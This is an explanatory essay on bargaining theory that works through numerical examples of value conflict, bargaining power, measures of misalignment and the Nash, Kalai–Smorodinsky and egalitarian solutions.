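# Bargaining between agents with conflicting values: how preferences and power shape the outcome

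## What a bargaining problem consists of

Bargaining theory studies how parties with partly opposed interests settle on one agreement when several agreements would leave them all better off than none. An employer and a union bargain over wages, two states over the terms of their trade, and a single seller and buyer over a price. *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) traces the formal theory to the mathematician John Nash in the early 1950s. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, describes two individuals who can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way", and who can therefore disagree over which way to choose. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, remark that nearly all human interaction fits this description, so a theory has to narrow it before it can reach any definite conclusion.

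In a simple bargaining problem, Ada and Ben must agree how to split 100 units of some good, and both get nothing if they fail. A feasible agreement is any pair of shares that adds up to 100 or less. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they get without an agreement, here 0 and 0, and each party's payoff in that pair is its fallback. A split of 60 for Ada and 30 for Ben is feasible but wasteful, since either could have the remaining 10 units without reducing the other's share. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible agreements from which neither party can gain unless the other loses, here the splits that use up all 100 units.

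Suppose the fallbacks are not zero, and without a deal Ada would have 30 units from elsewhere and Ben 10. Ada's reservation value, the worst terms she would still accept, is 30, and Ben's is 10. The range of acceptable deals on the frontier runs from 30 for Ada and 70 for Ben to 90 for Ada and 10 for Ben. The gains from agreement are what the parties get beyond their fallbacks, so an equal split leaves Ada 20 units better off and Ben 40. Their gains add up to 60 anywhere on the frontier within this range, so every extra unit that one party gets comes from the other. If the fallbacks were 70 and 40, no split of 100 could satisfy both, and two sensible people would part without a deal.

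In *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Roth (1977) reduces a bargaining problem to a set S of payoff pairs and one point s in it, the status quo. He requires S to be compact and convex. Compactness means roughly that the payoffs have limits and S includes its own edge, so that a best point exists. Convexity means that a straight line between any two points of S stays inside S. Nash assumes this because the parties can always agree to let chance decide between two deals, and a coin toss gives each party an expected payoff halfway between the two. The model leaves out who the parties are, what they are dividing and how they talk to each other, except where these affect the payoffs.

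### Utility

The payoffs in S are utilities, and units of the good often measure them poorly, because the first 50 units may matter far more to Ada than the next 50. Nash takes his concept of utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote the founding book of game theory. In their sense, a utility function compactly describes how someone would choose between lotteries.

A utility function for Ada assigns 0 to her worst outcome, no units, and 1 to her best, all 100 units. Suppose she can choose between 36 units for certain and a lottery that pays 100 units with probability q and otherwise nothing. She takes the 36 units when q is small and the lottery when q is close to 1. At some q in between she is indifferent, and if that q is 0.6, her utility for 36 units is 0.6. Suppose the same procedure gives 0.5 for 25 units and 0.71 for 50. Unlike Ada, who is averse to risk, Ben finds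 50 units for certain exactly as good as an even chance of 100. The same holds for every other amount, so his utility is his share of the total. An equal split therefore gives Ada a utility of 0.71 and Ben 0.50, which is the point (0.71, 0.50).

For this to work, Ada's preferences must be consistent. Nash assumes that she can rank any two prospects, that her ranking is transitive, and that she is indifferent to replacing one part of a lottery with something she likes equally well. He also assumes continuity, which means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery over A and C is just as good to her as B. (The printed text mistakenly has C instead of B here.) Under these assumptions, she has a utility function in which the utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

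Ada's choices do not completely determine her utility function. If u describes them, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Nash sets each party's zero at the outcome without cooperation, but the size of the unit of utility remains arbitrary. On every such scale, Ada's first 25 units of the good are worth as much to her as the remaining 75, because each step covers half the distance in utility from her worst outcome to her best. Whether her gain is larger than Ben's depends on the scales chosen for each of them.

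Nash's barter example shows why utility numbers alone can't tell us who did better in a trade. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat; they have no money. Nash lists each man's utility for each item, and his theory selects the trade in which Bill gives everything but the box for everything but the hat. On the listed numbers, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by three would raise his gain to 15 without changing any choice he would make between goods or between lotteries.

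People do compare one person's gain with another's, often with good reason. A mediator who thinks that Ben needs the units more than Ada does may well be right, but she cannot derive that judgement from the parties' choices between lotteries. Nash notes that when utility is roughly proportional to money over the range in question, both parties can use money as their scale, and his solution then gives them equal profits. However, equal profits can still mean very different things to a rich party and a poor one.

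### Two questions about the same problem

Given the set of payoffs and the disagreement point, theorists can ask which agreement a fair arbitrator should pick. In the axiomatic approach, they list general conditions that a good choice ought to meet, such as lying on the Pareto frontier, and then work out which rules for choosing meet all of them, without modeling offers and refusals. They can also ask which agreement two self-interested parties will reach under given rules, such as who makes the first offer and what happens after a refusal. In the strategic approach, they write those rules down as a game and look for its equilibria, the combinations of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice.

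In practice, approach and question are not clearly separated. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derives the same solution from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. In *The Bargaining Problem* he calls the selected agreement a fair bargain, but he also means it as the amount of satisfaction each party should expect to get, which is closer to a forecast. Binmore and colleagues also treat the solution as a prediction. They expressly set aside what a just agreement would be or how a reasonable arbiter would decide, and they use both axioms and games to predict the outcome. Strategic models assume procedures so specific that they seldom occur in real life, whereas an axiomatic rule gives a quick answer for any problem but is hard to assess on its own. It is therefore useful to check whether someone who cites an axiomatic solution is recommending it or predicting it.

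### Why rationality alone leaves the split open

Even two perfectly rational parties need an arbitrator or elaborate rules, as a game that Nash published in 1953 shows. In this game, now known as the Nash demand game, Ada and Ben each name a demand at the same time, without consulting each other. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

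Suppose Ada demands 70 and Ben 30. If Ada asks for more, the demands exceed 100 and she gets nothing; if she asks for less, she gets less. The same holds for Ben, so 70 and 30 form an equilibrium. So do 50 and 50, 99 and 1, and every other division of the 100 units. With demands in whole units, the encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* counts 101 equilibria. It leaves out one more, in which both parties demand all 100. Both then get nothing, and neither can do better by changing only their own demand.

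It is rational for Ada to demand whatever Ben will leave her, and for Ben to demand whatever Ada will leave him, but this doesn't determine what either should demand. An equal split is an obvious place to meet, but according to the entry, asking for 50 becomes the rational choice only if it is common knowledge that the equal split is what stands out, meaning that each party knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, the economist Thomas Schelling denies that "rational expectations" can support a symmetric solution. His argument starts from how one would identify an irrational expectation, which is hard to do in the demand game. If Ben expects Ada to ask for 60 and therefore asks for 40, and Ada does ask for 60, it is difficult to say what mistake either of them made.

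Nash solved this problem by assuming that the parties are slightly uncertain how much there is to divide, so demands adding up to a little over 100 still have some chance of success. The probability h that both demands go through is 1 as long as they add up to 100 or less, and falls smoothly towards zero beyond that. If Ada demands x, she expects x times h. Asking for a little more gains her h per extra unit and loses her x times the rate at which h falls. At her best demand the gain and loss balance, so x equals h divided by that rate. Ben's best demand satisfies the same equation, with the same h and the same rate, so the two demands must be equal. As the uncertainty shrinks, both approach 50. When utilities are not proportional to units, the demands approach the Nash solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks.

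*Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, a preliminary working paper by Duman and Trockel (2020), argues that this derivation of equal division, which appears to assume almost nothing, assumes equality from the start. Duman and Trockel make the blur affect the two parties unequally by raising h to the power 1/(2α) in Ada's payoff and to the power 1/(2(1−α)) in Ben's, where α is a number between 0 and 1. When α is 0.5, this is the ordinary blurred game. When α is 0.7, Ada's demand approaches 70 and Ben's approaches 30. They prove that for each α exactly one equilibrium of the demand game is stable in this sense, and that every efficient split is the stable one for some α.

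The mathematics is simple and seems right, but the unequal version needs more justification. In the ordinary version, h is the probability that the two demands are compatible, and it applies equally to both parties because they succeed or fail together. Using different powers of h means that Ada treats the same doubt as a smaller risk than Ben does. Ada gets more if there is a reason for this difference, but equal treatment is the natural default without one. Either way, the split depends on an assumption about how the parties differ, as well as the assumption that they are rational.

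### Three things called bargaining power

In everyday speech, people attribute such differences to bargaining power, a phrase that covers several things. One is a better fallback, because Ada has reason to refuse more offers if she can get 30 units elsewhere. Another is a larger bargaining weight, the number α above. In general, a party's weight is the exponent on its gain in the unequal version of the Nash solution, and the two weights add up to one. When utility is proportional to units, each party gets its fallback plus its weight times the total gain from agreement.

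A better fallback can produce the same deal as a larger weight, as the first two rows below show. But the two lead to different deals when the amount to be divided changes.

| Fallbacks (Ada, Ben) | Ada's weight | Split of 100 units | Split of 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 10 | 0.5 | 60, 40 | 110, 90 |
| 0, 0 | 0.6 | 60, 40 | 120, 80 |
| 30, 10 | 0.3 | 48, 52 | 78, 122 |

Ada's fallback gives her a fixed advantage that matters less as the total grows, while her weight gives her a fixed proportion of the gains. In the last row, Ada has the better fallback but the smaller weight, so which party is weaker depends on which kind of power we mean.

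Negotiators also differ in skill. Some get more than others would from the same position because they spot trades the other side has missed, hide how badly they need a deal, or avoid giving way too early. Binmore and colleagues recall that economists for years attributed the split to a vague "bargaining ability", and that von Neumann and Morgenstern attributed it to psychological traits outside their model. Nash assumed that the parties are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences, so neither has anything to find out or conceal.

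Ada's weight of 0.6 might come entirely from the rules of the negotiation, or from a deadline that puts more pressure on Ben, rather than from her skill. We can test this by having them switch places, so that Ada gets Ben's fallback, deadline and turn to speak, and he gets hers. If she still does better than he did in that position, the difference is skill.

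## How the parties' values can conflict

The parties' values determine which agreements are available to them, and power affects which of these they reach. Ada's and Ben's values can conflict in several ways, and some differences make agreement easier, so a wider gap between their values does not always make the negotiation harder.

Ada and Ben have rival claims when both want the same thing and whatever one gets is unavailable to the other, as with the 100 units. They have different priorities when each cares most about something that matters less to the other. Ben is directly opposed to Ada when he counts her gain as a loss, even if it takes nothing from him. Many disputes mix all three. For example, two brothers, one a pianist and the other a sailor, may both want their parents' house, agree at once on who should have the piano and who should have the boat, and still resent each other's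 good luck.

### Two resources and their frontier

Suppose Ada and Ben can divide one unit of X and one unit of Y as they like, and each gets a payoff of 0 if they don't reach a deal. Ada puts weight p on X and 1 − p on Y, while Ben puts 1 − p on X and p on Y. If Ada gets x units of X and y units of Y, her payoff is px + (1 − p)y. Ben gets the rest, so his payoff is (1 − p)(1 − x) + p(1 − y). Getting everything is worth 1 to either of them, and for now neither cares what the other gets.

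When p is 0.5, Ada and Ben each value X and Y equally, so their payoffs sum to 1 however they divide the resources. The frontier is a straight line between the two points where one party gets 1 and the other gets 0. Their claims are purely rival, just as they would be if they were dividing a single resource.

When p is 0.8, Ada cares mostly about X and Ben mostly about Y. If Ben starts with everything, giving Ada all of X raises her payoff by 0.8 and lowers his by only 0.2, which leaves them with 0.8 each. Giving her all of Y as well would lower his payoff by 0.8 and raise hers by only 0.2. The frontier therefore consists of two straight lines that meet at (0.8, 0.8), well outside the line for p = 0.5. Splitting both resources equally would give them only 0.5 each.

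When p is 1, each party can have everything it wants, and the corner is at (1, 1). In general, the payoffs at the corner sum to 2p, so the parties gain more from agreement when their priorities differ more.

*Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises Report* (Kersten and Noronha, 1997) describes this in terms of the directions in which each party would like to move from a given offer, and calls the parties strictly opposed at that offer if no small change would help both. At p = 0.5, Ada and Ben are strictly opposed at every division. At p = 0.8, they are not strictly opposed when each holds half of everything, because swapping a tenth of a unit of X for a tenth of a unit of Y raises both payoffs by 0.06. The swaps can continue until one party runs out of something to trade, so at every point on the frontier one party holds all of at least one resource.

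Two parties can disagree about every issue and still both gain by trading one issue against another. In an invented case from Kersten and Noronha, a union wants a higher salary and a lower production target for a bonus, and the management wants the opposite on both. They settle on a salary of $4,700 and a target of 3,300 widgets. An analyst then finds a deal that both sides prefer, which is possible because they trade salary against widgets at different rates. They keep the original settlement anyway, partly because the managers doubt that they can state their own trade-offs so precisely. How much both sides can gain also depends on the offer, since these rates may change as the salary rises or falls.

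Parties with similar values may have the least to trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether groups with different moral views could bargain their way to a good future, imagines two people who care about worship but have different gods. They probably have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The essay also points out that one use of a resource can sometimes serve two views. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise, instead of dividing the resources between them. The two worshippers can't do this, because they agree that nobody can worship two gods at once.

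### When one party minds the other's gain

Suppose Ben loses k for each unit of Ada's payoff, so his payoff is what his resources are worth to him minus k times hers. He accepts a deal only if his payoff is at least 0. At p = 0.8 and k = 0, he would accept even a deal that gives Ada everything. At k = 1, with p still at 0.8, his resources must be worth at least as much to him as hers are to her, so Ada can get at most 0.8, at the corner.

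At k = 2, Ben's resources must be worth twice as much to him as Ada's are to her, and he can no longer give up all of X. While he hands over X, his resources are worth 1 − 0.25a to him when Ada's payoff is a. Setting this equal to 2a gives a = 1/2.25, or about 0.44. The same calculation for other priorities gives the most that Ada can get in a deal Ben accepts:

| Priorities | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
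|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| p = 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Opposition matters less when the parties have different priorities, because Ada can compensate Ben with something she values little. But opposition also reduces what they can gain from those differences. Once k exceeds 1, Ben no longer accepts the corner where each party has its favourite resource, and the deals he accepts lie on a straight line, as they would with pure rival claims.

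Ben's opposition alone never rules out every deal. Even at k = 100, he would rather have nearly everything and let Ada have about 0.01 than have nothing. Every deal can be ruled out only if Ada also opposes Ben. If she loses j for each unit that Ben's resources are worth to him, some deal helps both as long as j times k is less than 1. When j and k are both 0.5, the corner at p = 0.8 still gives each party 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. When both are 1, Ada's payoff is the value of her resources minus the value of his, and Ben's payoff is the exact negative of hers, so no deal can help both, whatever their priorities.

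In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik expects two parties to have room for a deal unless their values are complete opposites. He represents each party's values as a list of weights, one for each issue, which may be negative. Two parties may want opposite things on one issue and the same thing on another, and the party that cares more about the shared issue can give way on the disputed one.

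How much the parties gain from a deal depends on what they would get without one, as well as on their values. Tomasik considers parties who would otherwise fight for total control, such as rival moral movements, and he notes an exception to his rule. If one side cares only about paperclips and the other only about staples, and neither minds risk, a guaranteed two thirds of the resources is worth no more to them than a two-thirds chance of winning everything. Similarly, if Ada and Ben would toss a coin for both X and Y without a deal, each would expect 0.5. They would then gain nothing by agreeing at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.8 the corner would still give each of them another 0.3.

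### Measuring the conflict with one number

Several researchers have tried to express the difference between two parties' preferences as a single distance. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) measure how closely an AI agent's preferences match those of the person it makes decisions for. For each of the two, they list the utility of every outcome, subtract a central value such as the average, and divide the results by a measure of their overall size. The distance between the two lists is then 0 for identical preferences and 2 for exactly opposite ones. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) similarly compares reward functions, the scores that a learning system is trained to increase, and uses correlation so that their scale doesn't affect the distance.

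With the usual root-mean-square measure of size, the distance is √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two parties' utilities. We can apply this formula to Ada and Ben, giving equal weight to the four divisions that leave X and Y whole.

| p | k | Distance | Payoffs if Ada gets X and Ben gets Y | Most Ada can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.33 |
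| 0.8 | 0 | 1.71 | 0.8, 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.71 | 1, 0.47 | 1 |

At p = 0.5 the distance is 2 with or without opposition, even though opposition cuts the most Ada can get to a third. The four divisions leave out no deal, which is where rival claimants' interests coincide. If we add it as a fifth outcome, the distances become 1.69 without opposition and 1.97 with it. This is better because the distance now differs between the two cases, but the result depends on how much weight the fifth outcome gets. Sourbut and colleagues recommend giving every outcome some weight but acknowledge that this leaves the exact weights open.

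The last two rows have the same distance for different reasons. If an outsider offered Ada an extra unit of X, Ben would be indifferent at p = 0.8 and k = 0. At p = 1 and k = 0.53, he would lose 0.53 and would give up some of his own resources to stop it. Different priorities and direct opposition can produce the same distance, but a mediator would need to know which one she was dealing with.

The distance between the weights that Ada and Ben put on X and Y for themselves is a poor measure of conflict. It is 0 at p = 0.5, where they have least to gain from trading, and largest at p = 1, where they have most to gain. It also doesn't depend on whether X and Y are both available. If Y is not available, Ada and Ben can only compete for X, but their weights are as far apart as before.

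The scale of each party's utilities is arbitrary, so any distance calculated from the raw numbers is arbitrary too. Dividing each party's utilities by their overall size removes this problem but requires choosing how to measure size. Sourbut and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, which one party values at −1, 0 and 1. If size means the largest number in the list, a party with values 1, 1 and −1 is as far from the first party as one with exactly opposite values, 1, 0 and −1. They exclude measures of size that allow this, but many others remain. Their separate measure for a whole group gives more weight to a party whose utilities vary more. This reintroduces a comparison between people that choices alone cannot support.

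The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a different measure in 1970, based on the feasible deals. Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, explains it as the share of a rectangle that the parties cannot reach. The rectangle's opposite corners are the disagreement point and the point where both parties would get their best payoff at once. In the two-resource example without opposition, this share is 1 − p, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0 as priorities diverge. This measure seems much closer to what we want, but it is 0.5 for every k of 1 or more, so it does not reflect the fall in Ada's best deal from 0.8 to 0.44.

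Hausken objects that the far corner of the rectangle is imaginary and should not matter to anyone thinking strategically. In his example, the measure rises from 1/6 to 2/3 when he adds high payoffs that neither player could get the other to allow. *Disagreement in Bargaining* (Malouf and Roth, 1981) tested the measure in an experiment and found that it was good at predicting how long people took to agree, but not how often they failed to agree. A sharp conflict of interest may therefore prolong a negotiation without making it likely to break down.

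Another option is to keep the issues separate. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) multiplies the probability that two agents' goals on an issue are incompatible by the geometric mean of how much they care about that issue. If wanting the same resource counts as incompatible, the score for X is 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.4 at p = 0.8 and 0 at p = 1. This measure handles priorities sensibly, but it counts the agents' goals as equally incompatible whether Ben wants X for himself or only wants to keep it from Ada. We need the frontier and the disagreement point to know what deals are possible, and a single number probably can't replace them.

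### Wants that are soon satisfied

So far, we have assumed that each extra unit of a resource is worth as much as the last. Now suppose that p is 0.5 but Ben gets no value from anything beyond a tenth of the total. Ada can then take the other nine tenths, for a payoff of 0.9, while Ben gets his full payoff of 1. Their payoffs sum to 1.9 even though they want exactly the same things, which is the same sum as with linear preferences at p = 0.95.

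Tomasik gives the example of egoists who want one immortal copy of themselves and have little use for the rest of the universe. A deal that guarantees them the small share they need could be worth vastly more to them than a slim chance of controlling everything. Forethought likewise argues that views that are easy to satisfy could get almost everything they want from only a small fraction of all resources.

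Forethought warns that the timing of a bargain matters, because once people have satisfied their modest wants, their remaining preferences for further goods may never level off. A party who is soon satisfied is hard to compensate. If Ben's resources can never be worth more than 1 to him and he loses 2 for each unit of Ada's payoff, Ada can never get more than 0.5, even if the supply of X and Y doubles. If Ben's preferences were linear, he would accept a higher payoff for Ada in return for a larger share of the new supply.

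### Values that admit no partial fulfilment

Some goods lose their value when divided. If Ada and Ben are bargaining only over a house that both want to live in, one gets a payoff of 1 and the other gets 0. Nash's model allows them to toss a coin, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.5.

*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* applies the same remedy to software agents that share a task. Their best joint plan has one role that takes 2 operations and another that takes 6, and it yields one unit of utility for them to share. The agents can't divide a role between them, but they can draw lots so that the first agent gets the easier role with probability 7/8. The first agent then expects to perform 2.5 operations and the other 5.5, and each expects to gain half a unit. The figures imply that the goal is worth 3 operations to the first agent and 6 to the second. One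 time in eight, the first agent therefore has to perform 6 operations for a goal worth 3 to it, and would rather back out.

A lottery therefore needs a way of holding the loser to the result. This matters more when the stakes are high, since someone who loses a house may have a strong reason to reopen the dispute. Some parties also prefer a lottery to a division. Tomasik imagines an agent that values matter in proportion to the square of its quantity. To this agent, half the matter is worth a quarter as much as all of it, while an even chance of getting all of it is worth half as much. He thinks such agents are rare. Even they gain from an agreed lottery only if the alternative, perhaps a fight with the same odds, would waste more resources.

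The other common remedy is a side payment, where Ada takes the house and pays Ben. This can be better than a lottery because neither leaves with nothing, but Ada needs to have the money. If she does not, they could sell the house and divide the proceeds, though a low price may leave both worse off than a lottery would.

Agreement is harder to reach when a party regards something as sacred and so refuses any trade-off. Philosophers have often held that compromises between principles or deep values are harder to reach than compromises between interests. *When Is It Hard to Compromise?* (Räikkä, 2025) re-evaluates that assumption. Moral values are not always an obstacle. In an example from Forethought, Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Her priority is recycling and his is litter, so both think the deal makes the world better.

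*PieArena* (2026), a study of negotiation by language models, assigns a utility of minus infinity to an outcome that a party will never accept. If a lottery has even a one-in-a-billion chance of such an outcome, its expected utility is minus infinity too. This violates the continuity assumption behind Nash's utilities, since no risk of the forbidden outcome is small enough to be worth taking. In practice, we should remove the forbidden outcomes from the set of possible deals and see which deals are left.

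An absolute prohibition can be almost harmless or can destroy most of the gains from agreement, depending on what it forbids. Suppose p is 0.8 and Ben will not let Ada own any part of Y, perhaps because it contains his family's graves. They can still agree that Ada gets X and Ben gets Y, which gives them 0.8 each. If his prohibition covers X instead, Ada can get at most 0.2, by taking all of Y, which leaves Ben with 0.2 as well.

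According to Tomasik, who summarises research by others, people become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when someone offers to pay them for it, but more willing when the other side concedes something sacred in return. If that is right, we cannot simply add a side payment to Ben's payoff, because the offer itself changes how he sees the deal. He may still accept an exchange of concessions even if he would refuse money.

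It is also difficult to tell whether a prohibition is absolute. A party that calls a demand sacred gains an advantage if the other side believes it, so it has an incentive to exaggerate. And anyone who gave an outcome a utility of minus infinity would have to refuse every action that made it even slightly more likely, which few people do. In many cases, a very large but finite loss is probably the better model, and the party could then in principle accept a small enough risk of the outcome, or accept the outcome in exchange for a large enough concession elsewhere.

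## Rules for choosing one agreement among many

A bargaining rule picks one pair of payoffs in every bargaining problem. Suppose Ada and Ben are splitting 100 units again, and neither gets anything without a deal. Ada's utility is her share and Ben's is the square root of his, so this time Ben is the risk-averse one. His utility is 10 if he gets all 100 units and 5 if he gets 25, so 25 units for certain are as good to him as an even chance of 100 or nothing.

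*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) illustrates the same problem with a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. The rules in the survey depend only on the set of payoffs S and the disagreement point d. Critics have objected that a fair settlement may also depend on what the dispute is about.

### The Nash solution

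The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains. If Ada gets a units, the product is a × √(100 − a). It is 354 at an equal split, peaks at 385 when Ada gets 66.7 units, and falls to 358 when she gets 80. Moving one unit from Ben to Ada raises her utility by a proportion of 1/a and lowers his by about 1/(2b), where b is his share, because a square root changes half as fast in percentage terms. The product stops rising when the two proportions are equal, which happens when Ada has twice as many units as Ben.

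Nash derived this rule from four axioms. In the table, F(S, d) is the pair of payoffs that a rule picks, where F₁ is Ada's payoff and F₂ is Ben's.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The chosen deal is on the Pareto frontier. | If y is in S, y₁ ≥ F₁(S, d) and y₂ ≥ F₂(S, d), then y = F(S, d). |
| Symmetry | If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same payoff. | If d₁ = d₂, and (x₂, x₁) is in S whenever (x₁, x₂) is, then F₁(S, d) = F₂(S, d). |
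| Independence of units | A new zero or unit for a party's utility does not change the deal. | If we replace every xᵢ in S and d by cᵢxᵢ + bᵢ, with cᵢ > 0, then Fᵢ becomes cᵢFᵢ + bᵢ. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing deals that the rule did not pick does not change its choice. | If T contains S and F(T, d) is in S, then F(S, d) = F(T, d). |

The product rule meets all four conditions. Any deal that gave one party more than the chosen deal and the other no less would have a larger product. Multiplying Ben's utility by 3 multiplies every product by 3, so the same deal still has the largest product, and removing other deals doesn't change that either. In a symmetric problem, every unequal deal has a mirror image with the same product, and a coin toss between the two has a larger product, so the rule picks an equal deal.

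Showing that no other rule meets them takes more work. We take any rule that meets them and apply it to the 100 units. We first divide Ada's utility by 66.7 and Ben's by 5.77, so that the Nash solution becomes the point (1, 1). By independence of units, this doesn't change which deal the rule picks.

On the new scales, Ada's and Ben's payoffs add up to 1.97 when she gets 50 units, 2 when she gets 66.7, and 1.97 when she gets 80. The sum can never exceed 2. If some deal had a larger sum, the parties could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that deal and (1, 1) otherwise. Close to (1, 1), the product changes by almost exactly as much as the sum, so this lottery would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the largest product.

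Let T be a larger problem, a square that contains S and has one side along the line where the payoffs add up to 2. T is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry require the rule to pick (1, 1) in T. S also contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule must pick (1, 1) in S as well. On the original scales, this deal gives Ada 66.7 units. The same steps work for every other problem. Without the symmetry axiom, the other three also allow versions of the rule with unequal bargaining weights.

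### The objection to the last axiom

Suppose Ben's utility is also his share, so that the Nash solution is 50 units each. A new law forbids Ben to own more than 50. This removes every deal in which he does better than Ada, but the Nash solution stays at 50 each. Ben now gets the largest share he could have, while Ada gets half of hers. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) reports the usual criticism that the axiom requires the same choice even when removing deals has greatly changed the balance of bargaining power.

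Nash defends the axiom by imagining that the parties restrict themselves. If they agree that 50 each would be fair, they should be willing to promise beforehand not to pursue deals that give Ben more, and this promise puts them in the same position as the law does. Deals far from the agreement also have little influence on it in the blurred version of the demand game, because each party weighs small changes to its own demand.

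These arguments support the axiom better as part of a prediction than as a principle of fairness. *Fair Bargains* accepts that the axiom may be a sensible criterion for one person's choices but questions whether it is a compelling requirement of fair arbitration. Someone who orders fish has no reason to change her mind when the kitchen runs out of steak, but an arbitrator who asks how much each side has conceded has reason to consider the deals that neither side will get.

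### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that takes these concessions into account. Howard Raiffa had described it in 1953. Let m₁ be the most that Ada could get in any deal that Ben would still accept, and m₂ the most that Ben could get in any deal that Ada would accept. The rule picks the deal on the frontier where both parties obtain the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

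(x₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂)

When Ben's utility is again the square root of his units, Ada's largest gain is 100 and Ben's is 10. The fractions a/100 and √(100 − a)/10 are equal when Ada gets 61.8 units, which gives each party 61.8% of its best payoff. When the law caps Ben's share and both utilities are proportional to units, Ada's largest gain is 100 and Ben's is 50, so she gets 66.7 units and he gets 33.3.

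Kalai and Smorodinsky keep efficiency, symmetry and independence of units, but replace the fourth axiom with individual monotonicity. If the set of deals grows from S to T and the other party's best payoff stays the same, a party must not end up with less: Fᵢ(T, d) ≥ Fᵢ(S, d).

The Nash solution violates this. In the two-resource example with p = 0.8, both rules give Ada X and Ben Y, for a payoff of 0.8 each. Suppose they could instead take on a joint project worth 1 to Ada and 0.75 to Ben. For any given payoff to Ada, the most Ben can get is at least as high as before, and each party's best payoff is still 1. But the product of their payoffs is 0.75 for the project and 0.64 for the old deal, so the Nash solution selects the project, and Ben loses 0.05 because of a new opportunity. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at 0.8 each.

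Ben can reasonably object to Nash's rule here, but Ada can also object to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The project would raise her payoff by a quarter and lower his by only a sixteenth, yet that rule gives her nothing for it.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's proof resembles Nash's, but it uses a smaller problem instead of a larger one. When both parties' gains are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for the 100 units is (0.618, 0.618). The four-sided set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.618, 0.618) and (0, 1) lies inside S and is symmetric, so any rule that meets the axioms picks (0.618, 0.618) there. S has the same best payoffs as this smaller set, so the rule must give each party at least 0.618 in S. Neither can get more, because the point is on the frontier of S.

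*Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* points out that Nash's fourth axiom and Kalai and Smorodinsky's are incompatible as long as we keep the other three. Hausken's objection to Axelrod's measure of conflict also applies to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, since it depends on the same imaginary point where both parties get their best payoff at once. This objection may be serious for someone who wants to predict a negotiation, but an arbitrator can reasonably use the point to measure what each side has given up.

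### The egalitarian solution

The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain, x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂, and makes this gain as large as possible. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied the wider family of rules that keep the two gains in a fixed ratio. If Ben's utility is √(100 − a), the gains are equal when Ada gets 9.5 units and Ben 90.5, because his utility for 90.5 units is also 9.5. Multiplying Ben's utility by 10 changes none of his choices but raises Ada's share to 61.8 units. The table shows her share under each rule.

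| Rule | Ben's utility is his share | Square root of his share | Ten times the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Egalitarian | 50 | 9.5 | 61.8 |

The two rules agree in the last column because both utilities run from 0 to 100 there. In general, we get the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by rescaling the parties' utilities so that their largest possible gains are equal, and then equalising their gains.

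Kalai's rule drops independence of units, except that adding a constant to a party's utility still makes no difference. In return, it satisfies strong monotonicity, meaning that neither party loses when the set of deals grows. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule does not satisfy this. If the legislature repeals the cap on Ben's share, his best payoff rises from 50 to 100, and Ada's share under their rule falls from 66.7 to 50. She would have a reason to oppose the repeal even though it rules out no deal that was possible before.

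To prove this, let the disagreement point be (0, 0) and the egalitarian solution be (g, g). The square with corners at (0, 0), (g, 0), (g, g) and (0, g) is a symmetric problem, so a rule that meets the axioms picks (g, g) there. S contains the square, so the rule must give each party at least g in S. If (g, g) is on the frontier, neither party can get more.

The equal-gains rule does not always reach the frontier. Suppose Ada and Ben are dividing 100 units, the law caps Ben's share at 30, and both utilities are proportional to units. The rule gives each of them 30 and wastes 40 that Ada could have used, so Kalai's theorem requires only that no other deal is better for both parties. We could give Ada the 40 spare units, but if the cap rose to 50, the rule would give each party 50 and Ada would lose 20, which violates strong monotonicity.

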